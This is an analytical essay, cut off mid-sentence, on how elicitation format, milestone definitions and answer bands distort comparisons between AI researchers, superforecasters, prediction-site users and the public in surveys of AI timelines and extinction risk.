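# How Question Format and Wording Distort Comparisons Between Groups of AI Forecasters

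## Who is compared, and how their forecasts are asked for

Forecasts about artificial intelligence come from AI researchers, generalists with a good record of predicting other things, users of prediction websites, and the public. Journalists and policy analysts often compare these groups, usually on when each group expects AI to reach some milestone, such as doing all the work that people do, or on how likely each group thinks AI is to cause a catastrophe. When one group's number is earlier or higher than another's, they tend to report the difference as a disagreement.

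Survey designers can ask for a year or a probability, describe the milestone in terms of tasks or occupations, and request the answer as a percentage or as odds. These choices, along with any examples or options shown to respondents, make up a question's *elicitation format*. Answers to questions about AI vary greatly with the format, so if two groups answered in different formats, part or all of the gap between their forecasts may come from the questions.

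### The groups and the surveys

AI researchers have the longest record. Since 2016 AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) among people who publish at leading AI venues. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in 2024. The first two rounds went to authors at the machine-learning conferences NeurIPS and ICML, and the later ones to authors at six venues. Respondents are mostly academics (82% in 2016). According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the latest round, the survey team thinks researchers at the frontier AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies publish less and less at the venues the survey draws from.

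A *superforecaster* is a generalist who earned the title by forecasting accurately in past tournaments. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which superforecasters and experts forecast threats to humanity's survival. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports the tournament's figure for human extinction from AI this century as near 3 per cent but omits which of the two groups gave it, so readers cannot use the figure to compare them.

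The same institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey of more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public, which began in June 2025. "Expert" is a broader category in LEAP than in ESPAI. The panel's early waves included 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy, so a LEAP expert is more likely to work on AI policy than to be a computer scientist. The public sample is also a little unusual, because it consists largely of people who took an especially active part in earlier studies. The institute reweights their answers to match the population of the United States.

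Prediction-site users come mostly from Metaculus, a website where registered users forecast on public questions and can revise their forecasts while a question is open. A footnote in *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) directs readers to a Metaculus question about when artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people at every kind of intellectual work) will arrive, and describes it as an ongoing survey. However, the respondents are people who came to the site and found the question interesting, not a drawn sample.

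### A forecast as a curve

Someone who has thought about when AI will reach a milestone rarely has a single year in mind. Vera, an invented forecaster, believes for example that the chance of the milestone not having happened yet halves every 20 years. She gives it a 50% chance of happening within 20 years, 75% within 40 and 87.5% within 60. Her *cumulative curve* shows her probability that the milestone has happened by each date. It starts at zero and keeps rising towards 100%. After *t* years, the probability is 1 − 2^(−*t*/20).

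A survey can take readings from this curve in two directions. A *fixed-year question* names some dates and asks how likely the milestone is by each of them. A *fixed-probability question* names some probabilities and asks in how many years the milestone will reach them. Vera's answers look like this:

| Question type | What the survey asks | Vera's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-year | How likely is it within 10, 20 and 40 years? | 29%, 50%, 75% |
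| Fixed-probability | In how many years does the chance reach 10%, 50% and 90%? | 3, 20 and 66 years |

The two rows have almost no numbers in common, but all the answers in them lie on one curve, so they constrain one another. If Vera puts the 10% point at 3 years and the 50% point at 20, her probability for 10 years must be between 10% and 50%. An answer of 5% would mean that the milestone was less likely to have happened by year 10 than by year 3, which is impossible. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017), the paper on the first ESPAI round, describes an ideal reasoner who has one such curve for any event. The two question types sample different points on it and are otherwise "logically equivalent", although real respondents do not treat them that way.

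The equivalence can fail when a forecaster thinks the milestone may never happen. If she sees a 20% chance of that, her cumulative probability levels off at 80%, and there is no year by which she gives the milestone a 90% chance. She can still answer a fixed-year question, but a fixed-probability question that asks for the 90% year forces her to leave a blank or make something up.

Each respondent's three answers also give only three points on a curve. To estimate the rest, the ESPAI team fits a gamma distribution, a flexible family of curves with two adjustable parameters, to each respondent's three pairs of year and probability, and then takes the mean of the curves. Vera's curve is a gamma distribution, so fitting either row of the table would recover it, apart from rounding. Someone whose curve is not a gamma distribution might get two slightly different fits from two consistent sets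 of answers. AI Impacts' reanalysis, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, instead joins each person's answers with curves that pass through them exactly, and takes the median across people. So "the year by which researchers see a 50% chance" in a news report is a point on a combined curve, and possibly no respondent wrote that year down.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that the 2023 round of the survey randomly assigned each respondent one question type, which they kept throughout to avoid confusion. Because no one answered both types, the survey cannot show whether any individual's answers would conflict, but it can test whether the two halves of the sample are consistent with each other. Because they were assigned randomly, the halves should hold much the same beliefs on average, and their combined curves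 should nearly coincide.

The dates in the fixed-year question have changed over time. In 2016 they were 10, 25 and 50 years ahead. For the 2023 round, the paper gives 10, 20 and 50 years as the usual set, while AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) lists 10, 20 and 40 for the survey's main question on human-level AI.

Many published forecasts are harder to place on a curve than any of these. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* lists AGI dates for well-known figures, including 2028–2030 for the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton and 2027–2029 for OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, but gives no probabilities for them. The dates could be when the forecaster first thinks AGI is possible or when he would bet on it, and on a curve as drawn out as Vera's, those dates are decades apart.

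### The wording of HLMI and FAOL

Two ESPAI milestones turn up again and again in comparisons between groups, and their wording matters enough to set out piece by piece.

The survey defines *high-level machine intelligence* (HLMI) as existing when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". It tells respondents to ignore "aspects of tasks for which being a human is intrinsically advantageous", such as being accepted as a jury member, and to think "feasibility, not adoption". Respondents must also assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption".

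The survey defines *full automation of labor* (FAOL) in two steps. An occupation counts as fully automatable once "unaided machines can accomplish it better and more cheaply than human workers". The survey then repeats the earlier exclusion, including the jury member example, and the instruction: "Think feasibility, not adoption." Full automation of labor arrives "when all occupations are fully automatable", meaning that for any occupation, "machines could be built to carry out the task better and more ..." than people can.

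The feasibility instruction excludes anything that might keep people in work after machines could replace them. If a machine could do all of a surgeon's work better and more cheaply, surgery would count as automatable even if the law or patients insisted on a human surgeon for another fifty years.

Definitions like these can be misreported. The ESPAI team took the term HLMI from an earlier survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, where it meant machines able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. ESPAI's definition is much more demanding, because it requires machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Grace and colleagues pointed out in 2017 that surveys using the less demanding definition should produce earlier dates, other things being equal. Yet *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review that lists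 ESPAI and LEAP among the major expert surveys, prints the older definition beside ESPAI's results. Anyone who relied on the review to choose a matching question for another group would choose the wrong one.

AI Impacts has kept its wording nearly constant, so its survey rounds can be compared with each other. Portfolio gives the year in which HLMI reaches a 50% chance as 2061 in the 2016 round, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. The pool of invited authors grew from two venues to six over these rounds, but a change of wording cannot account for the nineteen-year shift. A follow-up survey that Baobao Zhang and colleagues ran in 2019 is harder to compare with this series. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) notes that they reworded or altered many of the questions.

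### How a format can pass for a disagreement

Suppose every member of an engineers' association and of a forecasting club holds exactly Vera's curve. The association asks its members in how many years the milestone will reach a 50% chance, and they write 20. The club asks its members how likely the milestone is within ten years, and they write 29%. A newspaper then reports that engineers expect the milestone by 2046, while forecasters doubt that it will come in the next decade. Both statements are accurate and describe the same belief, but most readers would conclude that the engineers expect the milestone sooner than the forecasters do.

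An attentive reader could untangle that case with a few more points on each group's curve. The problem gets worse when people misread their own curves. Suppose that anyone who has to state a probability, engineer or club member, puts it ten percentage points too low, while everyone gets the years right. Over 10, 20 and 40 years the club now reports 19%, 40% and 65%. A straight line between the last two points crosses 50% at 28 years, while the engineers still say 20. This time the analyst has sensibly put both groups on the same scale, but still finds an eight-year gap even though the groups hold the same beliefs.

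A *framing effect* is a change in answers caused by asking the same question in a different form. It doesn't distort a comparison if both groups get the same form and it shifts their answers equally. But if the groups get different forms, the form becomes a *confound*, a second difference between the groups that could produce the gap an analyst attributes to the first. The gap that the invented analyst attributes to being an engineer came from the questionnaires. If the two organisations had swapped them, the engineers would have come out as the sceptics. Format can also hide a disagreement. If the club had truly expected the milestone sooner than the engineers did, the ten missing points might have brought its answers level with theirs.

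Careful drafting does not eliminate framing effects. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, the ESPAI team tests its questions by having people explain aloud how they interpret them. Answers were still sensitive to framing in the early rounds, and the team has kept all the variants in the survey since then.

A fairer comparison gives both groups the same question forms, as the 2016 survey did. In aggregate, respondents who had studied as undergraduates in Asia gave HLMI a 50% chance within 30 years, while those who had studied in North America gave it a 50% chance within 74 years. Question types were assigned at random in both groups, and Grace and colleagues included question type in their statistical test of the effect of region, so a mismatch of forms is unlikely to explain the 44-year gap. A form could still shift one group's answers more than the other's, which is called a *group-by-format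 interaction*. Random assignment does not rule this out, but it does allow researchers to test for it.

Besides comparing what groups believe, people compare how accurate they are, to decide whose forecasts deserve more weight. The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. The engineers' answers imply a 50% chance of the milestone within 20 years, and the club has said 40%. The engineers will score 0.25 whether or not the milestone arrives by 2046, while the club will score 0.36 if it does and 0.16 if it does not. Either way, one group will get a better score than the other, even though neither knew anything that the other did not.

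Scoring the groups on a hundred milestones would not fix this, because the format pushes all of the club's answers in the same direction. If the groups' shared beliefs are right on average, this shift worsens the club's score by 0.01 points per question. If those beliefs are more than five percentage points too high on average, the club finishes ahead because of its question format, and its members are wrongly credited with better judgment.

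## Checking whether two groups were asked the same question

Checking whether a gap between two groups came from their questionnaires requires comparing the questionnaires themselves, because summaries can be unreliable even when the people who ran the survey wrote them. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a post on the eighth wave of LEAP, defines AGI in its main text as a system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional. A footnote describes a different milestone, a system that beats "the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks". The panelists probably saw the main text's definition, since its wording is fuller, but confirming that would require the questionnaire.

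A reader can make the check with a table that has one column for each group and one row for each item in the list below. Each cell holds the exact words used, and each row is marked same, different or unknown. For every row that differs, the reader notes which way the difference should push the answers. Only a difference that pushes the same way as the gap between the groups' answers can explain that gap. For example, if researchers give an earlier date than the public despite being asked about a harder milestone, the milestone can't be the reason, and this strengthens the case that researchers really do expect AI sooner.

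The date of each survey goes at the top of its column because AI forecasts become outdated quickly. On 26 October 2026, Metaculus users' middle estimate for *When will the first general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020) was 8 November 2030. A year earlier, it was June 2033.

1. *Quantity asked for.* Note whether each group had to give a year or a probability, and which statistic the publisher reports. Vera, the invented forecaster, has a median of 20 years but a mean of about 29, because her curve has a long tail of late dates. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a prediction market that copies a Metaculus question, displays an expected year of 2036, which is a mean, while Metaculus displays a median. And some percentages are not probabilities of the event at all: LEAP once asked what share of its panelists would choose each of three scenarios, as *A major flaw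 in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) points out.

2. *Unit and answer scale.* Respondents may give percentages or odds, and may type a number or tick a band. Someone who puts a risk at 0.1% can type that into a box. If the lowest band is "under 5%" and the analyst codes each band by its midpoint, the same person goes into the data at 2.5%, which is 25 times higher.

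3. *Milestone definition.* Take it apart: which tasks, how many of them, better than whom, and at what cost. "Every task" is harder than "almost all tasks", and beating top professionals is harder than beating the median person. Harder milestones should get later dates, although survey results don't always follow the logic. In the 2024 round of ESPAI the 50% date was 2042 for HLMI and 2098 for the automation of all occupations, Portfolio reports, though a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job.

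4. *Feasibility or adoption.* A machine that someone could build will normally come before one on sale, which comes before one that most firms use. Reviewers sometimes misfile questions here. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes ESPAI's full automation of labor as requiring "economic deployment", when the survey tells respondents to think of feasibility and not adoption. A reader who trusted the review might match it with a survey about actual job losses.

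5. *Conditions assumed.* ESPAI respondents assume that science continues without major disruption. A forecaster who sees a 10% chance of a war that halts research can ignore it there, but has to count it in a question with no such clause. Conditions that remove obstacles bring dates forward.

6. *Dates offered.* People with no firm view may take the dates in a question as a hint about what is reasonable, and "10, 20 and 50 years" is a different hint from "by 2030". The dates also fix which points on the curve come from respondents and which come from the analyst's fitting method.

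7. *Preceding questions.* A respondent who has just estimated the chance of human extinction still has extinction in mind at the next question. Published summaries rarely give the order, so this row will often read "unknown".

8. *Examples shown.* An example gives respondents a sense of how hard the milestone is. If it is an easy task, they may picture a less capable machine than the definition describes.

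9. *Who decides that the event has happened.* It may be the respondent's own imagination, a panel's vote or a website applying its rules. A forecaster who expects the judge to be slow or strict should add the delay to her date.

### The general-AI dates of 2026

Well-known forecasts of general AI available in late 2026 give medians or 50% dates of 2027, 2030, 2042, 2047 and 2050. The table applies the checklist to the four questions behind these dates. The wording of the harder Metaculus question comes from the copy on Manifold.

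| | ESPAI researchers | LEAP experts and superforecasters | Metaculus, weakly general AI | Metaculus, general AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 2042 | 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters) | 3 September 2027 | 8 November 2030 |
| When asked | December 2024 | April–May 2026 | Continuously; value of 26 October 2026 | Continuously; value of 26 October 2026 |
| Quantity | Years or probabilities, combined into one curve | A probability, then a year | A date | A date |
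| Definition | "every task better and more cheaply than human workers" | Beats the "90th percentile professional" in "every primarily non-physical occupation", on 90% of useful tasks, at up to 5 times the human cost | A "weakly general AI system" | A "single unified software system" that passes set tests, including a "2-hour, adversarial Turing test" |
| Feasibility or adoption | Feasible | "commercially available" | "devised, tested, and publicly announced" | "devised, tested, and publicly announced" |
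| Condition | Science continues undisrupted | The event happens before 2100 | None in the question | None in the question |
| Who decides | Each respondent | More than half of LEAP's panelists | Metaculus, by its criteria | Metaculus, by its criteria |

Only LEAP's own comparison between groups passes every check. Its experts and superforecasters answered the same question in the same three weeks, so differences in question format can't explain the three-year gap between their answers, 2050 and 2047. That gap is small compared with the 26 years between the experts' own 25% and 75% dates, 2039 and 2065.

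ESPAI's 2042 and LEAP's 2050 are much harder to compare. Most of the differences should have made LEAP's date earlier. LEAP's question excludes physical work, requires only 90% of the tasks in each occupation, and allows the machine to cost up to five times as much as a person. LEAP also ran sixteen months later, and ESPAI's dates had moved closer with every round. A few differences should have made LEAP's date later. The system has to be on sale, and its users have to convince half the panel that it qualifies, so a panelist who expects AGI in 2040 and five years of argument about whether it qualifies should answer 2045.

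I don't think these numbers show whether LEAP's experts or ESPAI's researchers expect general AI sooner. The answer depends on which ESPAI question is compared with LEAP's, and the wording doesn't settle which is the closer match. On balance, LEAP's experts seem to expect it later, perhaps by more than eight years. But LEAP's definition is based on occupations, and when ESPAI asked about occupations, its researchers gave 2098, which is 48 years later than the date from LEAP's experts.

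The Metaculus dates are earlier still, and an obvious possible reason is the definition. Passing a fixed list of tests is probably easier than outperforming strong professionals in every office job. However, some of the Metaculus criteria include robotics, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, which would make them harder to meet, and LEAP's definition excludes it. Because the definitions differ, the 17-year gap between Metaculus users and LEAP's superforecasters can't be attributed to the people. The two Metaculus questions give some idea of how much wording can change forecasts within one community. About 1,800 users have answered one and 1,900 the other, many of them presumably the same people, and the medians are more than three years apart.

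The Metaculus page also shows why it matters who decides whether a system qualifies. Beside each date, the site prints a range, normally the middle half of the combined forecast. For weakly general AI, that range began on 23 September 2026, a month before the date of the copy. About a quarter of the forecast probability therefore fell on days that had already passed, while the question was still open. Some users may not have updated their forecasts. Others may believe that a qualifying system exists and that Metaculus has yet to recognise it.

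### Working out the effect of a condition

LEAP's panelists gave the probability that more than half of them will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. They also gave the year they expect this to happen, if it does. The median expert put the probability at 80% and the year at 2050.

So 2050 is not the year by which experts see an even chance of AGI. It leaves out the 20% of cases in which the panel never agrees, or agrees only after 2100. To put those cases back, multiply each conditional probability by 0.8:

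| By the end of | If it happens before 2100 | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

An overall chance of 50% corresponds to 0.5 / 0.8 = 62.5% in the middle column. That is halfway between 50% and 75%, so linear interpolation between 2050 and 2065 gives a date of about 2057. This is a fairer figure to compare with ESPAI's 2042, because the researchers ESPAI surveyed were not asked to assume that HLMI arrives this century. The apparent gap between the two groups grows from 8 years to about 15, even though the underlying forecasts are unchanged.

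LEAP's experts and superforecasters both gave 80%, so the correction affects them alike. But two other groups could both report a conditional median of 2050 while one thinks AGI before 2100 is 95% likely and the other thinks it is 50% likely. Their unconditional probabilities of AGI by 2050 would be 47.5% and 25%, yet a headline that gave only the year would make them appear to agree exactly.

The 40% is approximate, because the median expert on one question need not be the median expert on the other. For example, three panelists might put the chance of AGI before 2100 at 80%, 50% and 95%, and the chance that it comes by 2050, if it comes at all, at 20%, 50% and 80%, respectively. The medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But the panelists' individual probabilities of AGI by 2050 are 16%, 25% and 76%, with a median of 25%. If the same answers were paired differently, 80% with 80%,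 95% with 50% and 50% with 20%, the median would be 47.5%. Anyone with the individual answers can avoid the problem by multiplying each panelist's two probabilities before taking the median.

### The American public and AI researchers

For *Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang and Dafoe (2019) surveyed 2,000 Americans about their attitudes to AI. The chapter *High-level machine intelligence*, from the Center for the Governance of AI, compares the public's forecasts with those of the researchers in the 2016 ESPAI round. The public's median forecast was a 54% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2028, 70% by 2038 and 88% by 2068. When Zhang and Dafoe combined the answers using ESPAI's method, the public's forecast reached a 50% chance in 2026, 35 years earlier than the researchers' 2061.

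Both surveys used the term "high-level machine intelligence" but defined it differently. The public's definition required machines to do "almost all tasks that are economically relevant today better than the median human", while the researchers' required them to do every task, and to do it more cheaply than human workers as well. The public also saw an example, the "subtle common-sense questions" that a travel agent would ask, which suggests a less capable machine than one that could replace a surgeon. Each of these differences should have made the public's date earlier, so each could explain some of the gap.

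The answer scales probably differed too. Nearly all the quartiles the chapter reports for the public are 30%, 50%, 70%, 88% or 97–98%. These are the midpoints of a common set of seven probability bands, which suggests that respondents chose a band for each answer. The public also gave probabilities only for fixed years, whereas ESPAI gave half its researchers the fixed-probability version.

Zhang and Dafoe saw the problem with the definitions and gave two reasons for thinking that it did not explain the gap. One was that the gap was too big, which is unconvincing because describing the milestone differently can evidently shift a survey's date by more than 35 years. In ESPAI's 2024 round, the 50% date for the automation of all occupations was 56 years later than the 50% date for HLMI.

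Their other reason was a pilot survey on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, in July 2017. They write that it used the researchers' definition and still produced early dates, with medians of 44% by 2027, 62% by 2037 and 83% by 2067. But the definition they print describes systems with "the intelligence of an average human being", which can complete tasks "as successfully as the average human can". This is much less demanding than the researchers' definition. Zhang repeated the claim in an interview with the Future of Life Institute, but granted there that the researchers' "higher bar" might have caused some of the difference.

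If Zhang and Dafoe used the wording they printed, the pilot can't serve the purpose they intended. A better test is to find researchers who answered a question closer to the public's. *Forecasting AI Progress*, which reports the late 2019 follow-up survey of researchers, used a definition that allowed for "almost every task". The older survey by Müller and Bostrom set an even lower threshold.

| Survey of experts | What machines must do | 50% date | Years after the public's 2026 |
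|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI, 2016 | Every task, better and more cheaply than workers | 2061 | 35 |
| Follow-up, 2019 | "every or almost every task" people can do | 2060 | 34 |
| Müller and Bostrom | Most professions, at least as well as a typical person | 2040–2050 | 14–24 |

The experts' forecasts are later than the public's in every row, which supports the conclusion that the public expected human-level AI sooner, but not the figure of 35 years. The gap could be less than half that size with a milestone closer to the one the public had in mind, though Müller and Bostrom's survey was also several years older and drew on different experts.

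The survey allows one comparison between groups that answered the same questions, because 195 of its 2,000 respondents had a degree in computer science or engineering. Their medians were 50% by 2028 and 70% by 2038, nearly the same as everyone else's. Their median was clearly lower only by 2068, at 73% against 88%. The data fit two explanations. One is that having such a degree is very different from working in AI research. The other is that much of the gap between the public and the researchers came from differences in the questionnaires.

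The chapter also compares the groups on whether high-level machine intelligence would be good or bad for humanity. Each member of the public picked one outcome, and 12% picked "extremely bad". Researchers spread probabilities over all the outcomes, and on average gave that one 9%. The 12% is a share of people and the 9% is a probability, so the difference between them is meaningless. Zhang and Dafoe avoided this problem by converting the researchers' answers to the public's scale, which runs from −2 to 2. The researchers averaged 0.08 and the public −0.17. The public was more pessimistic on this scale, but only by a quarter of a point, and the conversion treats a single choice as if it were an average over outcomes.

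### The audience at a talk on superintelligence

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports surveys of the audience at a talk Nate Soares gave at Harvard in March 2026 on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he co-wrote. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which regards advanced AI as a threat to human survival. Of about 180 attendees, 89 completed both surveys. Before the talk, their median answer for the chance that AI causes human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was in the 40–60% band, and the mean was 50.5%. The paper compares these figures with ESPAI's 2023 results, a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%.

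The core of the question was worded identically in both surveys, but the Harvard version added an instruction to assume that AI companies "proceed largely unimpeded by external intervention". It also replaced the empty box with seven bands: under 5%, 5–20%, 20–40%, 40–60%, 60–80%, 80–95% and above 95%.

Sorting the researchers' answers into the audience's bands puts both groups on the same scale. A researcher who wrote exactly 5%, the median answer, belongs in the 5–20% band, which Kestin and Soares code as 12.5%. The medians are then 50% for the audience and 12.5% for the researchers, so the gap shrinks from 45 points to 37.5. Recoding can't close the gap, because everyone in the audience's median band put the risk at 40% or more. It also can't remove any effect of seeing the bands. Five of the seven lie above 20%, and the middle one is labelled "roughly a coin flip", which may attract people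 who have no idea.

The added condition should have raised the audience's answers, since outside intervention is one of the ways a catastrophe might be averted. To see how much it could explain, suppose a researcher puts the overall risk at 5% but would say 50% if companies were left alone. Then she can't think there is more than a 10% chance that they will be left alone. At 10%, she must also think that intervention removes the danger entirely, because 0.1 × 0.5 already accounts for her 5%. Some researchers may believe this, but it would be strange if the typical one did.

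The benchmark is also out of date. Portfolio reports that by the 2024 round, the researchers' median had risen to 10% and their mean to 18.3%. AI Impacts did not publish those results until September 2026, after Kestin and Soares had written their paper. The new median is still within the 5–20% band.

So the audience stated higher probabilities than the researchers, and the form of the question is unlikely to be the whole reason. This doesn't show that the public is more worried than researchers are, and Kestin and Soares don't claim that it is. They list self-selection among the likely causes, along with the condition, the bands and the passage of time. Researchers disagree so widely that self-selection could explain much of the difference. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) uses the same 1,321 ESPAI answers and finds that the middle 90%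 of them run from 0% to 70%. A group of researchers who had chosen to spend an evening on the same book might have answered much as the Harvard audience did.

The before-and-after comparison of the audience is more reliable, because the same people answered the same question twice. After the talk, 29 of them moved up at least one band and 6 moved down, and the mean rose by about 6 points. The abstract leads with a rise in the median from 50% to 70%, but those 20 points are a single step between neighbouring bands, and 61% of the participants did not change their answer. The study had no comparison group, so it can't separate persuasion from a wish to agree with the speaker, a possibility that Kestin and Soares acknowledge. Their observation that self-described experts moved only downwards is based on two people out of ten.

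The audience also said whether they agreed with a 2023 Center for AI Safety statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Before the talk, 93% agreed, compared with 70% of US voters in a 2023 poll and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. All three groups saw the same statement, but the audience had just given a probability of human extinction and rated their confidence in it, which could have made them more likely to agree. Kestin and Soares suggest that the high figure is consistent with a growing sense of priority as AI has advanced. The two comparison figures don't support this, since the later one is about 30 points lower. The three groups also come from different populations, and the audience had chosen to hear Soares speak.

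## Asking for a year or asking for a probability

Researchers know more about this difference than about most of the others on the checklist because AI Impacts has tested it experimentally in ESPAI since 2016. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked half the respondents for a year and half for a probability on every question about timing, from folding laundry to HLMI.

The HLMI question had 1,714 usable answers that year, about 850 in each half. With randomly assigned groups that large, a big gap between their typical answers almost certainly comes from the difference between the questions.

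Among people who answered fixed-probability questions, and so named years, the combined forecast reached a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years after the survey, in 2040. Among those who answered fixed-year questions, and so gave probabilities, it took 34 years, until 2057. Both groups came from the same profession and were surveyed in the same month about the same milestone. The published date of 2047 comes from pooling the two groups with equal weight.

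The combined date moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, a change that Grace and colleagues reported in their abstract. The format had a larger effect, but it doesn't explain the change between rounds, because both rounds used both formats. Even the later of the two 2023 figures, 34 years, was below the combined 2022 figure of 37 years.

Anyone comparing ESPAI with another survey should therefore use the half of ESPAI whose question format matches the other survey's. The matching figure for researchers in 2023 is 2040 if the other group only named years and 2057 if it only gave probabilities. The American public in Zhang and Dafoe's survey gave only probabilities. If the format affects the public as it affects researchers, it made the public's date later, so it can't explain any of the 35-year gap and may have narrowed it.

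### What the researchers wrote down

The figures of 17 and 34 years are points on fitted curves. The answers themselves show the same thing without any fitting. Tom Adamczewski's reanalysis for AI Impacts gives these figures for HLMI in 2023:

| Question | 15th percentile | Median | 85th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 2 | 5 | 20 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 7 | 20 | 50 |
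| Years until a 90% chance | 15 | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 0% | 10% | 50% |
| Chance within 20 years | 4% | 30% | 75% |
| Chance within 40 years | 10% | 50% | 95% |

The two halves of the table can be compared directly at 20 years. People asked for years gave a median of 20 years for a 50% chance, but people asked for the probability at 20 years gave a median of 30%.

The two formats give waiting times that differ by a factor of two at both probabilities where their medians can be compared directly. The median for a 10% chance was 5 years among people who named years and 10 years among the half who named probabilities. For a 50% chance, it was 20 years and 40 years. The gap in percentage points is less regular. Drawing straight lines between the medians of the people who named years gives about 23% at 10 years and 77% at 40, compared with 10% and 50% from the other half. The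 gap grows from about 13 points at 10 years to 20 at 20 years and 27 at 40, so an analyst who corrected for the format by adding a fixed number of points would be wrong at most dates.

Answers also differ far more between researchers than between the two formats. In the middle 70% of answers, the date for a 50% chance ranges from 7 to 50 years away. The format effect is easy to miss in any one person's answer, but it shifts a whole group's answers in one direction, which distorts comparisons between groups asked in different formats.

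The table leaves out the means because a few extreme answers can distort them. The mean answer for a 90% chance of HLMI was about 457,000 years. Grace and colleagues recorded "never" or "infinity" as 100 million years, and four or five such answers among 850 would produce that mean. An equally sceptical respondent in the other half, who were asked for probabilities, would write 0% three times and barely move the average. Comparing raw means across formats would therefore make the people who named years look like extreme sceptics, even though their medians are earlier.

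Adamczewski also compares the two formats for a less exotic milestone, the automation of retail sales jobs. The median respondent asked for a probability by 2043 gave 50%. Among those asked for the year when the probability would reach 50%, 2043 was at the 85th percentile, so a typical opinion in one format was a rather sceptical one in the other. The answers differed even more for later dates. Half of those asked about 2073 gave a probability of 90% or less, while more than 85% of those asked for a year put the 90% point before 2073.

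### The other rounds

Grace and colleagues note in the journal version of their paper that the fixed-year questions produced later dates in all three ESPAI rounds, in 2016, 2022 and 2023. The effect also appeared in the 2019 follow-up survey.

For 2016 and 2019, the size of the format effect comes from regressions. They estimate how the logarithm of the waiting time, the number of years until a respondent gives the milestone a 50% chance, changes with the question format, holding variables such as region of study constant. A coefficient of *b* therefore multiplies the waiting time by e^*b*. In the 2016 data, Grace and colleagues found a coefficient of −0.341 for the fixed-probability format. Since e^(−0.341) is 0.71, people who named years gave waiting times about 29% shorter.

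*Forecasting AI Progress* reports that in 2019 the fixed-probability format made timelines "57% shorter". This looks like a mistake. The coefficient in its regression table is −0.570, and e^(−0.570) is 0.57, so the timelines were 57% *as long*, or 43% shorter. The error is hard to spot because the coefficient and the remaining fraction happen to have the same digits.

| Survey | Measure | Waiting time when people name years |
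|---|---|---|
| ESPAI, 2016 | Regression on individual dates | 29% shorter (95% interval 1–49%) |
| Follow-up, 2019 | Regression on individual dates | 43% shorter (95% interval 17–61%) |
| ESPAI, 2023 | Combined curves | 50% shorter |

The intervals are calculated from the published standard errors. They overlap so much that the rising percentages don't show that the effect is growing. The 2023 figure also compares group curves instead of individuals.

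*Forecasting AI Progress* warns that none of its significant regression results would remain significant after correcting for the number of variables tested. This is less of a concern for question format than for a variable that happened to stand out among many, because the 2016 survey had already found a format effect in the same direction and the much larger 2023 survey found it again.

The 2019 team also went back to the people who had answered in 2016. They could match 49 of them, each of whom got the same format both times: 27 named years and 22 gave probabilities. The HLMI definition and the dates offered stayed the same as well. Their median answers were:

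| Question | 2016 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 17 | 20 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 47 | 40 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 97 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 2% | 1% |
| Chance within 20 years | 10% | 4% |
| Chance within 40 years | 22% | 10% |

Judging only by those who named years (the top half), these researchers hadn't changed their minds in three years, but judging only by those who gave probabilities (the bottom half), they had become much more doubtful, with every median falling by half or more. The statistical tests in *Forecasting AI Progress* show the same split, with a p-value for a change of 0.86 among those who named years and 0.03 among those who gave probabilities.

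With only 27 and 22 people, the two subgroups may have changed their minds differently regardless of the question format, and finding a significant change in one but not the other does not prove that the changes differed. But the panel shows that format can affect the apparent trend as well as the apparent level. If one organisation asks its group for years and another asks its group for probabilities, the groups' views could seem to diverge over time when they aren't diverging.

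### Why the answers differ

The ESPAI team has documented the effect but has not settled on a cause. Several explanations are plausible, and the published answers provide some evidence about each.

If people take the dates in a fixed-year question as a hint, a given date should get a higher probability when it is the latest one shown than when it is the earliest.

The 2016 and 2019 surveys allow a rough test, which neither team set out to run. Both asked about a long list of narrower milestones. In 2016 the fixed-year questions about them offered 10, 20 and 50 years, and in 2019 they offered 1, 5 and 10. So ten years was the nearest date in 2016 and the furthest in 2019. The fixed-probability questions used 10%, 50% and 90% both times, which makes them a useful control: if researchers had simply become more optimistic about AI, those answers should have moved as well. Here are the medians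 for six of the milestones:

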